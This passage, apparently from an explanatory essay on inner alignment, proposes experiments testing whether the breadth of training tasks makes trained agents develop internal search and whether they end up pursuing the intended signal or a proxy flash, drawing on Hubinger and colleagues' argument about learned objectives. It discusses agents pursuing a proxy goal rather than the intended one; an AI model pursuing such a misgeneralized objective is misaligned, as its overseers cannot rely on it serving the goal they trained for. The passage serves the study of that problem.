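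To find out how the breadth of training tasks affects these results, researchers would have to repeat the measurements on agents that differ only in their training tasks. If Hubinger and colleagues' argument is right, signs of search should become more common as the number of tasks that need different policies grows, and adding tasks that share a shortcut should make little difference. Comparing agents trained on equally large collections of each kind would test this directly. The same agents could also be tested with the lever and flash separated, where some had trained on tasks that differ in what they reward and others on tasks that differ only in layout. If the agents trained on varied rewards followed the signal and the others followed the flash, the choice of training tasks would have shaped what the agents pursue as well as how well they learn.
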